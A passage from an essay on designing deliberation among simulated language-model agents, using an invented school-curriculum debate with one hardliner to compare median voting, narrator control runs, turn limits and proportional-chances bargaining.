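The median reduces the effect of his vote from 0.09 to 0.05. It also caps that effect, which would be the same at 0.7 as at 1.0. But the five citizens' own median rises by 0.16, just as their mean does, because a median is calculated from people's positions regardless of why they hold them. Reporting the median therefore doesn't make the hardliner harmless, since it addresses only the smaller part of the problem.

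In a divided group, a single hardliner can move the median more than the mean. If the five citizens stand at 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, adding a hardliner at 1.0 raises the mean from 0.4 to 0.5 but the median from 0.1 to 0.5. Taking a median also requires options that lie on a line, and "let parents inspect the materials" doesn't obviously lie between keeping the lessons and cancelling them.

Neither Abedini and colleagues nor Kaesberg and colleagues tested a median or an agent that could speak but not vote. The arithmetic does not depend on how language models behave. It is not yet known whether agents would speak or listen differently if they knew that one of them had no vote.

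### Reasons or persistence?

None of these counting rules shows whether the 0.16 is bad. The citizens may have moved because the hardliner had a point, for instance that a textbook misrepresents his faith, or because he repeated his demand in every round. A third run without the hardliner can help separate these explanations. In this run, a neutral narrator with no vote reads out his arguments once at the start and never speaks again.

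Suppose, still in the invented example, that the citizens end at 0.40 when they are given the arguments alone. The arguments then account for 0.10 of their movement, and the remaining 0.06 came from the man's repetition, his tone or his place in the discussion. If they had ended at 0.31, nearly all of his influence would have come from these other sources, and it could fairly be called "capture". If they had ended at 0.46, his persistence would have added nothing, and a designer who suppressed him would only have kept his reasons from being heard.

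The comparison depends on how the narrator presents the hardliner's arguments. A neutral voice that opens the debate may carry more authority than an angry participant, and the run would then overstate what the arguments can do. The narrator should keep the original wording where possible, because Dhayalkar found that wording alone can change how far agents move. If the hardliner answers objections with new arguments, the researcher has to decide whether the narrator reads those too. If the hardliner offers no arguments, the narrator can report only his demand, which is a useful control. Each version needs many runs, since differences of 0.06 could easily arise by chance.

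The comparison also needs a run with a hardliner who only restates his demand. If he moves the citizens as far as the original hardliner did, the original's arguments probably weren't what moved them.

### Limiting the number of turns

Persistence works over repeated rounds, so one safeguard is to allow fewer of them. More rounds did not help the groups that Amayuelas and colleagues studied recover, and Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall slightly as agents talked for longer before voting, although it jumped up again at ten rounds. A short debate can stop a stubborn agent from winning the others over, but it can also end before they have understood a good argument that takes time to explain.

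A limit on the hardliner's own turns is more precise. He might speak in the first round and once more before the vote, while the citizens talk throughout. But if the program pastes his earlier messages into every new prompt, the citizens still see them in each round, whatever the speaking rules. Kaesberg and colleagues' agents could see messages from no more than two turns back. With a similar limit, the hardliner's points would drop out of the discussion unless another agent repeated them. None of these studies compared full and limited message histories with a hardliner in the group.

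A fixed end to the discussion also prevents derailment only if everyone knows what happens when time runs out. If the lessons continue by default, a man who wants them cancelled gains nothing by stalling. But if the school needed a decision to introduce them, he could block them by filling every round with objections.

### Bargaining and lotteries

Majority voting gives the citizens no reason to offer the hardliner anything, since they can outvote him five to one. Requiring unanimity lets him block every proposal. Philosophers have proposed a rule between these two for a different problem, how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea that she should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates bargain,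 propose compromises, trade votes and then decide.

Their preferred rule is proportional-chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. In the school debate, the hardliner's one vote in six would give cancellation a 17% chance. This gives both sides a reason to bargain. Suppose each citizen values keeping the lessons unchanged at 1, keeping them with an inspection right for parents at 0.9, and cancelling them at 0. Without a deal, a citizen can expect 5/6 × 1 = 0.83, so she would prefer the inspection right. The hardliner values cancelling the lessons at 1, the inspection right at 0.3, and keeping the lessons unchanged at 0. He can expect 0.17 without a deal, so he would also prefer the inspection right.

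One time in six, the lottery would impose an option that five of the six participants reject. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. The delegates must not know about the switch, which is easy to arrange when they are imaginary. It would also be easy with simulated citizens, whose prompts could describe a lottery that the program never holds. A hardliner who bargained would then secure the inspection right, and one who rejected every offer would lose the vote. A council could not run a real assembly this way for long, because people would notice.

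The parliament also limits a participant who insists that his cause outweighs everything else. The main rival approach multiplies the stakes under each theory by the confidence that theory deserves, then adds the results. Under that approach, if six participants counted equally, a hardliner who rated cancellation at 1,000 would outweigh five citizens who each rated keeping the lessons at 10. In the parliament he has one delegate, and a higher rating doesn't give him more bargaining power. He can still gain influence on the issue he cares about most by conceding on others.

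Bargaining has the unusual advantage of not requiring anyone to give reasons. A hardliner who thinks he owes nobody an argument can still say what he would settle for. However, the result is a compromise among interests rather than the reasoned agreement that Habermas wanted, and a hardliner who values nothing short of full cancellation will not bargain. Newberry and Ord's proposal is also theoretical, and they did not test it on language models. The closest thing to a test is Cooper and Velásquez's debates, in which every agent was willing to name changes that would satisfy it. Agreeable models might well concede far more than their assigned interests justify. A researcher could check this by fixing each agent's values in advance, as in the example, and counting the deals that leave an agent worse off than no deal.

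Newberry and Ord acknowledge that majority preferences in their parliament can form a cycle. With three equal blocs, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Whoever sets the order of pairwise votes can then choose the winner, so a simulation should put all the options on one ballot. Newberry and Ord also leave open which options belong on the ballot, and the designer has to decide this because no voting rule can. On Gutmann and Thompson's view, a proposal to bar children of one faith from the school should not have a one-in-six chance of success or serve as a bargaining chip.

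Some disputes can be settled without choosing a single winner. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) discusses dividing charitable donations among the causes that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to one's confidence in each theory. A school can't divide a lesson this way, but it can excuse the children of parents who object. The hardliner would then decide only for his own child. He would probably reject this, since he wants the school to stop teaching the other religions to any of the children.
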